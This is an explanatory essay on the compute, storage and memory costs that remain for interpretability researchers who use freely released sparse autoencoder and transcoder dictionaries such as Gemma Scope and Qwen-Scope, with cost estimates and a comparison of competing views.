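# The compute that independent researchers still need once feature dictionaries are free

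## What a feature dictionary is and what the free ones cost to make

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. At each layer, it computes an *activation* for each token, which is a vector of some thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output from its activations. Looking at the numbers one at a time rarely helps much, because a single entry of the vector (a neuron) tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap.

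A *feature dictionary* is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a shallow network, trained on a finished model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Researchers can then collect the texts on which one direction is active and try to give it a name, such as "Chinese", "online scams" or "refusal". Training these dictionaries takes a lot of computing. Since 2024, Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team, and smaller groups and individuals have trained them on openly available models and released them for free.

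Independent researchers, meaning anyone who works outside the large AI companies, have the most to gain from free dictionaries. Their resources differ enormously, from a student with a free notebook to a university group with a share of a cluster. For the student, the download page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one of Google DeepMind's sets of dictionaries, has options for Colab and Kaggle, two services that lend out a processor through the browser, and a few lines of code load the weights. Both the student and the group can skip training a dictionary when a free one suits them. The compute they still need depends on what a dictionary does and which parts of a study it replaces.

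### Sparse autoencoders

The most common kind of dictionary is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rebuilds an activation from a few active parts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the report on DeepMind's first release, write it as an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

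The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The output $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ weights, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each weight by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Each learned direction is a *latent*. *Feature* is best kept for a latent that someone thinks represents a concept, since training doesn't guarantee that a latent represents anything.

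Training adjusts the two matrices to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the number of latents with a nonzero weight multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, the dictionary reconstructs activations closely but uses so many latents at once that nobody can interpret the result, while a large $\lambda$ makes it use few latents and lose information. No setting is correct, so producers train several dictionaries at the same location with different sparsity. This is why the main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs when counted by location and width, and more than 2,000 when each set of weights is counted separately.

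The function $\sigma$ differs between releases. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. The number of active latents changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate one. The Qwen team uses a simpler rule, Top-k, which keeps the $k$ largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

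A dictionary's *width* is its number of latents, $M$ in the formulas, and its *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. The smallest dictionaries in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) are for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and activations of 2,048 numbers. Each layer's dictionary has a width of 32K (32,768, sixteen times 2,048) and, in the sparser of two versions, an L0 of 50. It represents 2,048 numbers that mean little individually as 50 weights on a list of 32,768 directions, with 99.85% of the latents at zero. Its encoder and decoder together hold about 134 million numbers, so one dictionary for each of the model's 28 layers makes 3.8 billion, more than twice the size of the model itself.

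### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a vector that carries the token's state from layer to layer. A *transcoder* takes an MLP block's input and learns to predict its output from a few active latents, so it approximates the block's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs a vector. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on DeepMind's second release, explains why this is useful. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection from a latent in one transcoder to a latent in a later one is linear, so a researcher can calculate how much the first contributes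 to the second. The same release adds a *skip* connection, a matrix that maps the transcoder's input directly to its output. This handles the linear part of the MLP block's computation, so the latents only have to model the rest.

A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) extends this to the whole depth of the model. Each latent reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. CLTs are designed this way because a model may build up one concept over several layers, and separate transcoders then record it as several latents that a researcher has to connect. McDougall and colleagues traced one prompt through Gemma 3 1B with both methods and needed fewer latents with the CLT to account for a given share of the influence on the output. One prompt is weak evidence, though they report that their comparisons generally agreed with earlier findings at the AI company Anthropic.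 CLTs are also larger. For a model with 26 layers, ordinary transcoders need 26 decoders and a CLT needs 351, one for each pair of a reading layer and a writing layer. DeepMind trained CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### The stages of a dictionary study

A study that starts from nothing goes through six stages. A free release takes over one of them outright and helps with three others.

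| Stage | What the researcher does | What a free release supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Feeds text through the model and picks up activations | Nothing |
| Store activations | Writes them to disk for reuse | Nothing |
| Train | Fits the dictionary to the activations | All of it, if the dictionary suits the question |
| Evaluate | Checks how well the dictionary rebuilds activations and whether its latents mean anything | Scores on the producer's own text |
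| Experiment | Changes latents and measures the effect on the output | The directions to change, and web demos |
| Interpret | Names latents and explains the result | Labels and example texts for many latents |

A released dictionary does not cover the first two rows. DeepMind and the Qwen team ran their models over billions of tokens, but what they publish is the dictionaries' weights, and a latent has no value until someone feeds the dictionary an activation. A researcher with a question about medical advice, for example, still has to run the model on medical text, though some studies may not need to store the results.

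The free dictionaries come already partly evaluated. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's true activations with each SAE's approximation and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens, and published the scores. The text came from the same distribution as the training data, so the scores give little evidence of how well the SAEs work on unusual text. They also warn that the field has no agreed measure of a good dictionary, and McDougall and colleagues repeat the warning a year later in almost the same words.

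A released dictionary supplies the feature directions, but researchers still have to run the model to experiment with them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models prepare later words in advance, uses ready-made transcoders with 163,840 latents each for the Qwen3 models. To test a latent, the experimenter changes the list of weights from $z$ to $z'$, computes $\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, adds $\Delta$ to the output of the MLP block and continues the forward pass. The matrix multiplication takes very little compute compared with the forward pass, which the experimenter has to repeat for every prompt and every change.

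Interpretation has had the most outside help. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for looking inside models, hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. Visitors can search over 50 million latents and other vectors, read the texts on which a latent is most active, and turn a latent up or down while a model writes. An update in early 2026 added the ability to draw attribution graphs for Gemma 3. These graphs map how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. A researcher could complete a small study of a handful of prompts there without renting compute, but a study of thousands of prompts would probably require it.

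### Hours, FLOP and dollars

Producers and users report compute in different units, so comparing their figures takes a few conversions. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. Some processors are several times faster than others, so a number of GPU-hours means little without the processor type.

The reference processor is NVIDIA's H100, which NVIDIA rates at about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real jobs reach only part of that. Half is a fair assumption for well-organised training, since Lieberum and colleagues measured 50.8% of the rated speed when they trained SAEs of width 131K on Google's TPU chips. Half the H100's rated speed is $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, or $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per H100-hour. This assumption is generous for small jobs. A model that generates text one token at a time for a single user spends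 most of its time moving weights around in memory and may reach a small fraction of the rated speed, so measured hours are a better guide than FLOP for that kind of work.

Dollar costs are harder to estimate than GPU-hours because H100 rental prices differ between providers and change from month to month. The dollar figures here are rough conversions at an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, which is not a market quotation. Anyone with a real quotation can scale them in proportion.

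### What the producers spent

Gemma Scope is now an old release, but it still has the most informative account of the resources used to make it. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, producing more than 30 million latents in total, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). They estimate that the work took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

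GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the standard rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A fifth of this is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 35,000 H100-hours, which is one H100 running for four years or 64 running for a little over three weeks. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $105,000. The true figure is probably higher, because "over 20%" is a lower bound and DeepMind worked in 32-bit precision, in which an H100 runs well below the speed assumed above.

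A hundred thousand dollars is less than one might expect for such a well-known project. The student with the notebook can't afford it, but a university group with a good grant could if it bought nothing else that year. I suspect storage and engineering would stop such a group before the $100,000 did. Twenty pebibytes is a lot of storage to keep attached to a training job, and the dollar figure leaves out the salaries of people who know how to run hundreds of training jobs from shared data.

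Later producers have published less about the resources they used. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December 2025 reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The training section of the technical paper has no total for tokens or compute. More parameters mean more arithmetic per token, so training presumably took more compute than in 2024, but nobody outside DeepMind can say how much more.

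The Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in May 2026, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. Its training description gives widths and sparsity levels but not the number of training tokens, the hardware or the training time. The total size can still be calculated from the details it gives. Each layer of each model has two dictionaries, for a total of 544, and their encoders and decoders have about 250 billion parameters combined, about a quarter as many as DeepMind's second release.

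A month later, another group at Alibaba, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported a smaller effort in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models on 5 to 9 billion tokens each. They used 14 H20-3e processors, which are slower than the H100, but do not say for how long. In June they promised the weights "in the coming months". Some universities own machines of that size, and individuals now publish dictionaries too. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-31B* page carries a set that David Chanin released in June 2026 for one of Google's newer models.

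People still train their own dictionaries even when free ones are available. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses ready-made transcoders from four sources, including Gemma Scope 2, but also trains and releases a further set. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), which studies how a model decides to use an outside program, gives the clearest indication of what such a set costs. Its transcoders took about 800 GPU-hours on NVIDIA B200s, including debugging. On paper, a B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100, so this is roughly 1,800 H100-hours, or $5,400, around a twentieth of the estimated cost of Gemma Scope. Once the transcoders are trained, one workstation card with 96 GB of memory is enough to reproduce the study's other reported experiments. A new study would also need compute for the runs that establish which experiments are worth doing.

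## Three views of what free dictionaries save

A released dictionary saves its users the cost of training it. It is harder to say how much of an outside researcher's total costs this removes, and researchers rarely argue about it directly. Their opinions appear in release announcements, the limitations sections of papers and funding requests. Some treat training dictionaries as the main obstacle, which a company can remove for everyone by paying once. Others expect every new question to require more spending, so that a release mostly makes it cheaper to start. There is also evidence for a third view, that a small team could always afford the one dictionary it needed and so saves far less than the producer spent.

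### A company pays once

Lieberum and colleagues start from the premise that SAE research outside industry is "limited by the high cost of training a comprehensive suite". They compare SAEs with two older techniques. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property in a model's activations. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, typically found by comparing activations from two sets of examples. Both need very little training, while training SAEs for every layer requires a computing cluster. Google DeepMind repeated the comparison in the technical paper on its second release and still called such suites costly.

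Copying a finished dictionary costs almost nothing, so the cost per user falls with every new user. If a hundred groups each base one study on Gemma Scope, its estimated $105,000 cost comes to about $1,000 a study. Central production also avoids repeated computation. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations from each location so that several training jobs with different sparsity settings could read them from the same servers. A hundred groups working separately would each have had to run the model over the text themselves.

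Some studies would be unlikely without released dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatic labels for latents hold up across languages and rewordings, using an SAE at each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. It repeats the core analyses on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries for the latter from *Llama Scope* (2024), another free release. It also varies width and sparsity to check that the result doesn't depend on them. Few small groups would train that many dictionaries for a robustness check.

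*CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAE interpretability, uses 93 ready-made SAEs and gives two reasons for not training its own. Avoiding the compute needed for training made it "feasible to focus on benchmarking", and standard public SAEs allow a fair comparison with earlier benchmarks, which more compute would not have provided.

Hosted tools replace the most of a researcher's own compute. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Its Gemma graphs use transcoders from Gemma Scope, so a visitor who types in a prompt uses Google DeepMind's transcoders, Anthropic's method and the host's processors. For "more sophisticated usage and research", Anthropic points to the code, which researchers have to run on their own machines.

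No producer defends the strong form of this view, that free dictionaries make independent compute unnecessary. Lieberum and colleagues hope to make ambitious research "easier", and Anthropic uses the same word. The Qwen team presents *Qwen-Scope* as an open foundation for community research and hopes to speed up practical work on models. The dictionaries from He and colleagues are intended as a useful resource. Success could even increase outsiders' spending on compute. When Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope in July 2024, they hoped that others would scale techniques developed on small models to modern ones, and a group that does so has a larger model to run.

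The clearest case of someone acting on the substitution view is a funding decision. *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, Tom McGrath's 2024 proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, asked for $10,000, all for compute. McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at DeepMind, planned to find the best way to train SAEs, make a set for GPT-2 small and move up to models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters as money allowed. He raised $4,025, including $4,000 from Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Gemma Scope papers. Nanda said he gave no more because DeepMind hoped to release SAEs itself at some point, so a large investment in other open ones risked duplicating the work.

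Nanda's reservation applied to a second supplier of dictionaries, not to outside research that uses or improves them, since his donations on Manifund include $55,000 for several months of independent work on better SAEs. A release can replace the compute that somebody else would have spent on a similar release, but it doesn't necessarily replace the compute needed for all the work that follows.

### Each question brings its own bill

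Google DeepMind, which provides its dictionaries for free, warns that using them can take a lot of compute. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* advises people who want to draw attribution graphs to consider dictionaries with 16K latents instead of 262K, because the compute needed for this kind of work "can grow very large", especially for bigger models.

The open problems that Lieberum and colleagues listed for outsiders also differ greatly in how much compute they need. One is to find out whether latents in neighbouring layers match up, and a first attempt could compare the directions in the released weights without running the model. Another is to detect or fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and this requires running the model on many such prompts. A third is to make SAEs handle circular features, which are concepts such as the days of the week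 that a model arranges in a ring. Testing an idea for this requires training new SAEs.

Researchers who need an SAE that hasn't been released either narrow their question or train their own. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) narrowed its question. It studies model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a quirk so that they can test whether interpretability methods find it. Because ready-made SAEs exist for only a limited set of models, the SAE part of the study covers only the organisms built on Gemma 3 1B. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) lists its dependence on existing SAEs among the threats to its validity. Its method saves the compute needed to fine-tune a language model, but only where somebody has already trained good SAEs.

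*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) shows why a large release may still lack the right dictionaries. It tests whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful, which requires SAEs that differ in controlled ways. Its researchers trained 90, covering five architectures and six sparsity levels on each of three models. Gemma Scope has thousands of SAEs, but they all use one architecture. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses public releases but adds eight training runs of its own on a 70-million-parameter model.

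Researchers had raised questions of this kind in funding proposals before Gemma Scope existed. One applicant on Manifund wanted to know whether a model trained on part of a dataset learns a subset of the features it would learn from the whole dataset. Most of the money was for A100 processors to train SAEs on both base and fine-tuned models. A general release would not have helped much, because the question is about pairs of models that differ only in training data.

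*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, calls the compute needed for training a major barrier to wider use of SAEs, since researchers have to repeat the training for each layer and often for several places within a layer. The survey appeared after both Gemma Scope releases, so free dictionaries had evidently not removed the barrier for everyone. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes to save money by training one SAE for a group of similar layers, says that interpreting the latents after training can cost thousands of dollars, even with automated methods. A dictionary that a researcher trains for one study lacks the labels that often come with a popular release.

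This is the best-supported of the three positions, though the evidence for it is biased. Researchers mention a missing dictionary when it gets in their way, but have no reason to mention the many times when a free one was good enough. The examples prove that some projects still need compute later, but they can't show how much is typical.

### One dictionary and a suite are different purchases

The SAEs that researchers trained themselves in these studies are all fairly small, and small SAEs are cheap. Adam Karvonen, who recommends a free SAE-training codebase that he helps develop, reports that six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B cost about $1.20 in total. He wasn't making a point about releases, and nobody seems to have argued in print that free dictionaries save small teams almost nothing. But if an SAE costs 20 cents, a team without the dictionary it needs could train one overnight, and the $105,000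 that DeepMind spent would be a poor measure of what a small team saves.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains one SAE at one layer for each of six models, including Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's GPT-oss, on about 206,000 activations per model. The least-trained SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on 4 billion tokens, nearly 20,000 times as many. These small SAEs only have to help separate unsafe cases from safe ones, not catalogue everything the model represents.

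A general-purpose dictionary has to meet a higher standard, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some idea of how good an SAE trained on little data can be. One of its measures is loss recovered, which is close to 1 when the model predicts text almost as well with the SAE's approximation as with its true activations. In one comparison, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.945, and one trained on a hundred times as much data scored only slightly higher, at 0.961. However, the SAE trained on less data used about 352 latents per token against 268, which makes close reconstruction easier, and it scored lower on automated interpretability (0.692 against 0.783). According to the paper's subtitle, good functional behaviour also "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". Two dictionaries can preserve the model's predictions equally well and still contain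 different features, which matters to anyone drawing conclusions from those features.

A suite costs more because it contains many more dictionaries, and much larger ones. Gemma Scope covers three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two widths each. At 20 cents each, its 2,000-odd SAEs would cost only about $400, so most of the expense comes from their size and the length of training. Compared with one of Karvonen's, a Gemma Scope SAE of width 131K for the 9B model has eight times as many latents, works on activation vectors about 1.6 times as long and is trained on 40 times as many tokens, so training it takes roughly 500 times the arithmetic.

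A single dictionary and a full suite also suit different kinds of research. Someone who wants to find a latent for flattery and turn it down needs a good dictionary at one suitable layer. Google DeepMind recommends its SAEs at a handful of layers for this kind of work, and its transcoders at every layer for attribution graphs. These graphs connect latents across layers, so a dictionary at only one layer is not enough. *Llama Scope* gives circuit analysis as an example of work that needs SAEs at several sites, and Lieberum and colleagues call a comprehensive suite essential for it.

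Even well-equipped producers cover a smaller share of layers as models grow. He and colleagues cover every layer of the two smaller Qwen3 models in their set, but only layers 0 to 8 of the 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The deflationary view is therefore persuasive for a study of one behaviour at one layer of a small model. It fails for studies of circuits, and it is weaker for anyone who doesn't know in advance which layer matters, since a full release lets them try every layer.

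### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

All three positions assume that dictionaries are worth having. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on rival methods, doubts that they deserved so much of the field's effort. He thinks that interpretability researchers converged on SAEs in 2024 before SAEs had a record of success to justify it, and that they would have done better to spread their effort over several methods. He estimates that the training compute for Gemma Scope cost more than $200,000, about twice the estimate used here, because he assumes chips that do less arithmetic per dollar. He argues that researchers could train thousands of tiny supervised models, such as probes, for the price of one large SAE. He also helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

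The usual defence of dictionaries is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. A probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception, but a researcher checking a model for unknown quirks has no examples to label. Potts replies that a dictionary may miss important concepts, because it has a fixed number of latents and nobody has shown that training reliably picks out the most important ones. If a concept is missing, the model may not represent it, or the dictionary may have failed to capture it. With SAEs alone, the only way to find out is to change the settings and train another dictionary.

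His argument about compute applies most strongly to whoever trains the dictionary. A researcher with a free dictionary and a researcher with a probe both start by running the model on some text, and the difference in compute after that is small. They can choose whichever method works better, though Lieberum and colleagues listed the comparison with steering vectors as an open problem. If no released dictionary covers the model, a dictionary also has to be useful enough to justify the compute needed to train it, which makes a probe much more attractive.

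Google DeepMind has moved some way towards Potts's priorities. When it announced its second suite, it said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hoped the community would find them useful. This matters for the substitution view because outsiders can use free dictionaries only if someone keeps producing them. Other suppliers have appeared since, but researchers who plan to study next year's models can't count on a free dictionary for them.

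### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four costs and conditions that researchers can measure, at least roughly.

- **The cost of an experiment.** If a typical study needs a few dollars of compute once the dictionary is free, substitution is close to true in practice. If it needs thousands, the release has only made it cheaper to begin. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) contains both kinds of work. It describes features in six models from public weights, activation data and explanations, but its causal experiments require running a model with features altered.
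- **The fit of the release.** A suite is worth most to people whose questions concern the models, layers and kinds of text that it covers. Each mismatch sends the researcher back to training, or to a narrower question.
- **The cost of retraining.** Cheap retraining would undercut the substitution view, because the release would have saved little, but it would also make a poor fit less serious. Expensive retraining makes a well-fitting release valuable and a missing one a real obstacle.
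- **The cost of checking quality.** A 20-cent dictionary is a bargain only if its owner can tell whether it is any good. If the tests and labels cost far more than the training, the low training price says little about what a usable dictionary costs, and a release that arrives with scores and labels saves more than its weights alone would suggest.

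## Running the model and storing its activations

A free dictionary takes as input activations from the model and site it was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention heads' outputs before the attention block's last matrix is applied, the MLP block's output, and the residual stream after the MLP block. An SAE for one site gives meaningless results at another. To collect activations, the researcher attaches a hook, a short function that copies the vector at the chosen site while the model processes text. DeepMind scaled the activations during training but adjusted the finished weights to compensate, so users can feed in the copied vector unchanged.

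### The cost of a pass

One run of the model over a text is a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens:

$$C_{\text{pass}} \approx 2\,N\,T \ \text{FLOP}$$

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the 6 FLOP that training takes, since training also computes gradients. This estimate leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so it is too low for very long documents.

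DeepMind trained most of its SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens. Running the 9-billion-parameter model over that much text takes $1.44 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. At the rate assumed earlier, this takes 80 H100-hours, which costs $240 at $3 an hour.

Using a finished dictionary takes far less text than training one. Google DeepMind used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 51 million tokens, to measure how often a dictionary's latents are active. Even on Gemma 3 27B, the largest model DeepMind's second release covers, a pass over that many tokens takes about an hour and a half on one H100 and costs less than $5.

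A researcher who only wants activations from a layer halfway through the model can stop the forward pass there and save about half the compute. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many small MLP blocks, take less compute to run than dense models of the same size. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token, so it needs less arithmetic per token than Gemma 2 9B, but the researcher still needs enough memory for all 35 billion.

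### The cost of storage

The size of a stored set of activations (a cache) depends on the number of tokens $T$, the length of the activation $d$, the bytes per number $b$ and the number of sites $s$:

$$S = T \times d \times b \times s \ \text{bytes}$$

Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. At 32-bit precision each number takes 4 bytes, so storing one site takes 14,336 bytes per token, thousands of times more than the token's few characters of text. For 8 billion tokens, that is 115 terabytes (104 TiB), which matches the figure of about 100 TiB that Lieberum and colleagues give for a single site and layer. They needed about 17 PiB for all sites and layers of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, out of a total of 20 PiB.

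A cache can also be small enough for a personal computer. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies SAEs to Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, whose activations each contain 1,152 numbers. The cache for 18 layers takes 336 GB in 32-bit precision, or about 4 million positions per layer, and an Apple computer produced it one cell at a time. The SAEs for each layer trained on a sample of 1 million of these positions, so a quarter of the cache would have been enough to train them.

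A large cache also has to be on fast disks, because SAEs go through their training data quickly. Lieberum and colleagues found that training one on Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than 1 GiB per second to keep the processor from idling. At exactly 1 GiB per second, reading the 115 TB once takes about 30 hours.

### Storing activations or running the model again

Researchers who train several dictionaries on the same activations can store the activations once or rerun the model for each dictionary. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual for the free training library SAELens, recommends caching for experiments with training settings but warns that a cache can take up a very large amount of disk space.

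Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expect this to hold in general. The table tests this against two current price lists. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, from a company that rents out processors, lists an H100 at $4.39 an hour in its standard service and large volumes of network storage at $0.05 per GB per month. Caltech's *Rates*, for the university's own cluster, works out at $1.44 per H100-hour in the lowest spending tier and $8 per TB per month for storage beyond a free 20 TB. The table applies both lists to activations from Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens, counting only the residual stream in each layer and ignoring Caltech's free storage.

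| | Runpod | Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model once more | $350 | $115 |
| Store one layer for 10 days | $1,900 | $310 |
| Store one layer for 100 days | $19,000 | $3,100 |
| Store all 42 layers for 10 days | $80,000 | $13,000 |
| Store all 42 layers for 100 days | $800,000 | $130,000 |

The claim fails at both sets of prices. Storing one layer for ten days costs about five times as much as another pass at Runpod's prices and almost three times as much at Caltech's. Storing all the layers compares even less favorably, because one pass produces every layer's activations at no extra cost, while the storage bill grows with each layer kept. At Runpod's H100 price, storage would have to cost less than $1 per TB per month, rather than the $50 Runpod charges, for the claim to hold even at ten days.

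Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a survey published by a rental marketplace, found prices of about $2 to $12 an hour. Even at $12, running the model again costs $960, about half the price of storing its activations at Runpod for ten days.

The number of tokens doesn't affect whether it is cheaper to store activations or run the model again, because both costs are proportional to it. Storage stays cheaper for longer with a larger model, because arithmetic per token grows faster with model size than the length of the activations does. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, running the model again becomes cheaper after about two days at Runpod's prices. For Gemma 3 27B, this takes nearly four days. Storing the activations in 16-bit precision doubles both periods.

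DeepMind's result may have been right for DeepMind. Google owns its disks and presumably pays much less for storage than Runpod's customers do. DeepMind also worked in 32-bit precision, and NVIDIA rates the H100 about fifteen times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. A pass at that speed would take 1,200 H100-hours and cost about $5,300 at Runpod, so regenerating one layer would cost nearly three times as much as storing it for ten days. That is still well short of ten times, and storing the layer for 100 days would again cost more than regenerating it.

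According to Lieberum and colleagues, limited disk space, slow disks, and settings fixed in advance all favour generating activations during training rather than storing them. Most small teams face the first two. Planning can help with the third, since a team that knows which four sparsity levels it wants can train four SAEs side by side on the activations from one pass. DeepMind stored its activations partly so that it could retrain SAEs whenever it wanted.

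Small caches can still be worth keeping. Activations for ten million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up 143 GB, which costs about $10 a month to store at Runpod. Rerunning the model to recompute them should cost less than 50 cents, but few researchers would give up the convenience of a cache to save $10 a month.

### Storing latents in place of activations

A dictionary can make the cache much smaller. If 50 latents are active on a token, the researcher can store each one as a 4-byte identifier and a 2-byte weight. This takes 300 bytes per token, while the raw activation of one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes 14,336, or 48 times as much. The cache of 8 billion tokens shrinks from 115 TB to 2.4 TB, and storing it at Runpod for ten days costs $40. The active latents of all 42 layers take 12,600 bytes per token, less than the raw activation of one layer.

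The encoder adds little compute to the pass if the study needs only one layer. An SAE with 131,072 latents takes about $9.4 \times 10^8$ FLOP to encode one of these activations, around 5% of what the model uses per token.

The saving depends on dropping the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. The error is a dense vector of 3,584 numbers, so storing it takes as much space as storing the activation. Researchers don't need the error if they only want to know which latents are active. Without it, they can still find the texts on which a latent is strongest, count how often two latents occur together, or train a classifier on the latents.

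Other studies need the true activation. A second dictionary trained on the first one's approximations would learn its errors, and comparing latents with an ordinary probe is only fair if the probe is given the full activation. Experimenters who change a latent and then run the rest of the model usually add the dictionary's reconstruction error back, because otherwise both the change and the missing error would affect the model's behaviour.

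The errors are large enough to matter. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested two transcoders from DeepMind's second release at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and they left 11% and 16% of the variance in their target unexplained. The share of unexplained variance is also a poor measure of how much the errors harm the model's predictions. SAEs on the residual stream leave about the same share unexplained as SAEs at other sites, but Lieberum and colleagues found that they damage predictions more, probably because all later layers read from that stream. Google DeepMind adds that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. If a researcher stored only the latents and can't find a concept in them, they have to run the model again to find out whether the dictionary missed it.

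### Fitting the dictionaries in memory

The dictionary has to share the processor's memory with the model. For activations of $d$ numbers, the encoder and decoder of a dictionary of width $M$ have about $2Md$ parameters in total. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, and Google DeepMind offers SAEs with 262,144 latents at every layer. Each SAE of that width has 2.8 billion parameters, so a set covering every layer has 175 billion, more than six times as many as the model.

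In 16-bit precision, the model takes 54 GB and each dictionary takes 5.6 GB, so the model and one dictionary fit on an 80 GB H100. The full set of dictionaries takes 350 GB, and holding it in memory alongside the model would take at least six H100s. Encoding at every layer is also slow because it takes over three times as much arithmetic per token as the model's forward pass. The 5% overhead for a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B therefore understates the overhead of studying every layer of a model.

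Even for a small model, the transcoders can have more parameters than the model itself. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers, so a set of transcoders as wide as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has 30 billion parameters.

Researchers can get round the limit by loading one layer's dictionary at a time:

1. Run the model over a batch of text and copy the activations of every layer into ordinary memory or onto a disk.
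2. Load the first layer's dictionary onto the processor, encode that layer's activations and save the active latents.
3. Replace the dictionary with the next layer's and repeat until the last layer, then delete the activations.

Gemma 3 27B's temporary activations for 100,000 tokens take 67 GB in 16-bit precision, which fits on a server with 125 GB of ordinary memory. Reading all 62 dictionaries from a disk at 1 GiB per second adds five or six minutes per batch, so larger batches reduce the reading time per token.

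*HalluSAE* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, loads its SAE dictionaries one layer at a time. It uses SAEs of width 131K at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and runs on eight cards, each a 48 GB version of the RTX 4090. The model takes about 37 GB in 32-bit precision, and each SAE takes 1.9 GB in 16-bit precision. The study reports a peak below 40 GB per card, which is about what one copy of the model and one SAE should need. Loading all 42 SAEs at once would have added 79 GB.

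This approach works for reading latents but is awkward for experiments that change latents at many layers during one pass. It also helps less with cross-layer transcoders, which have so many decoders that Google DeepMind had to split them across many devices for training.

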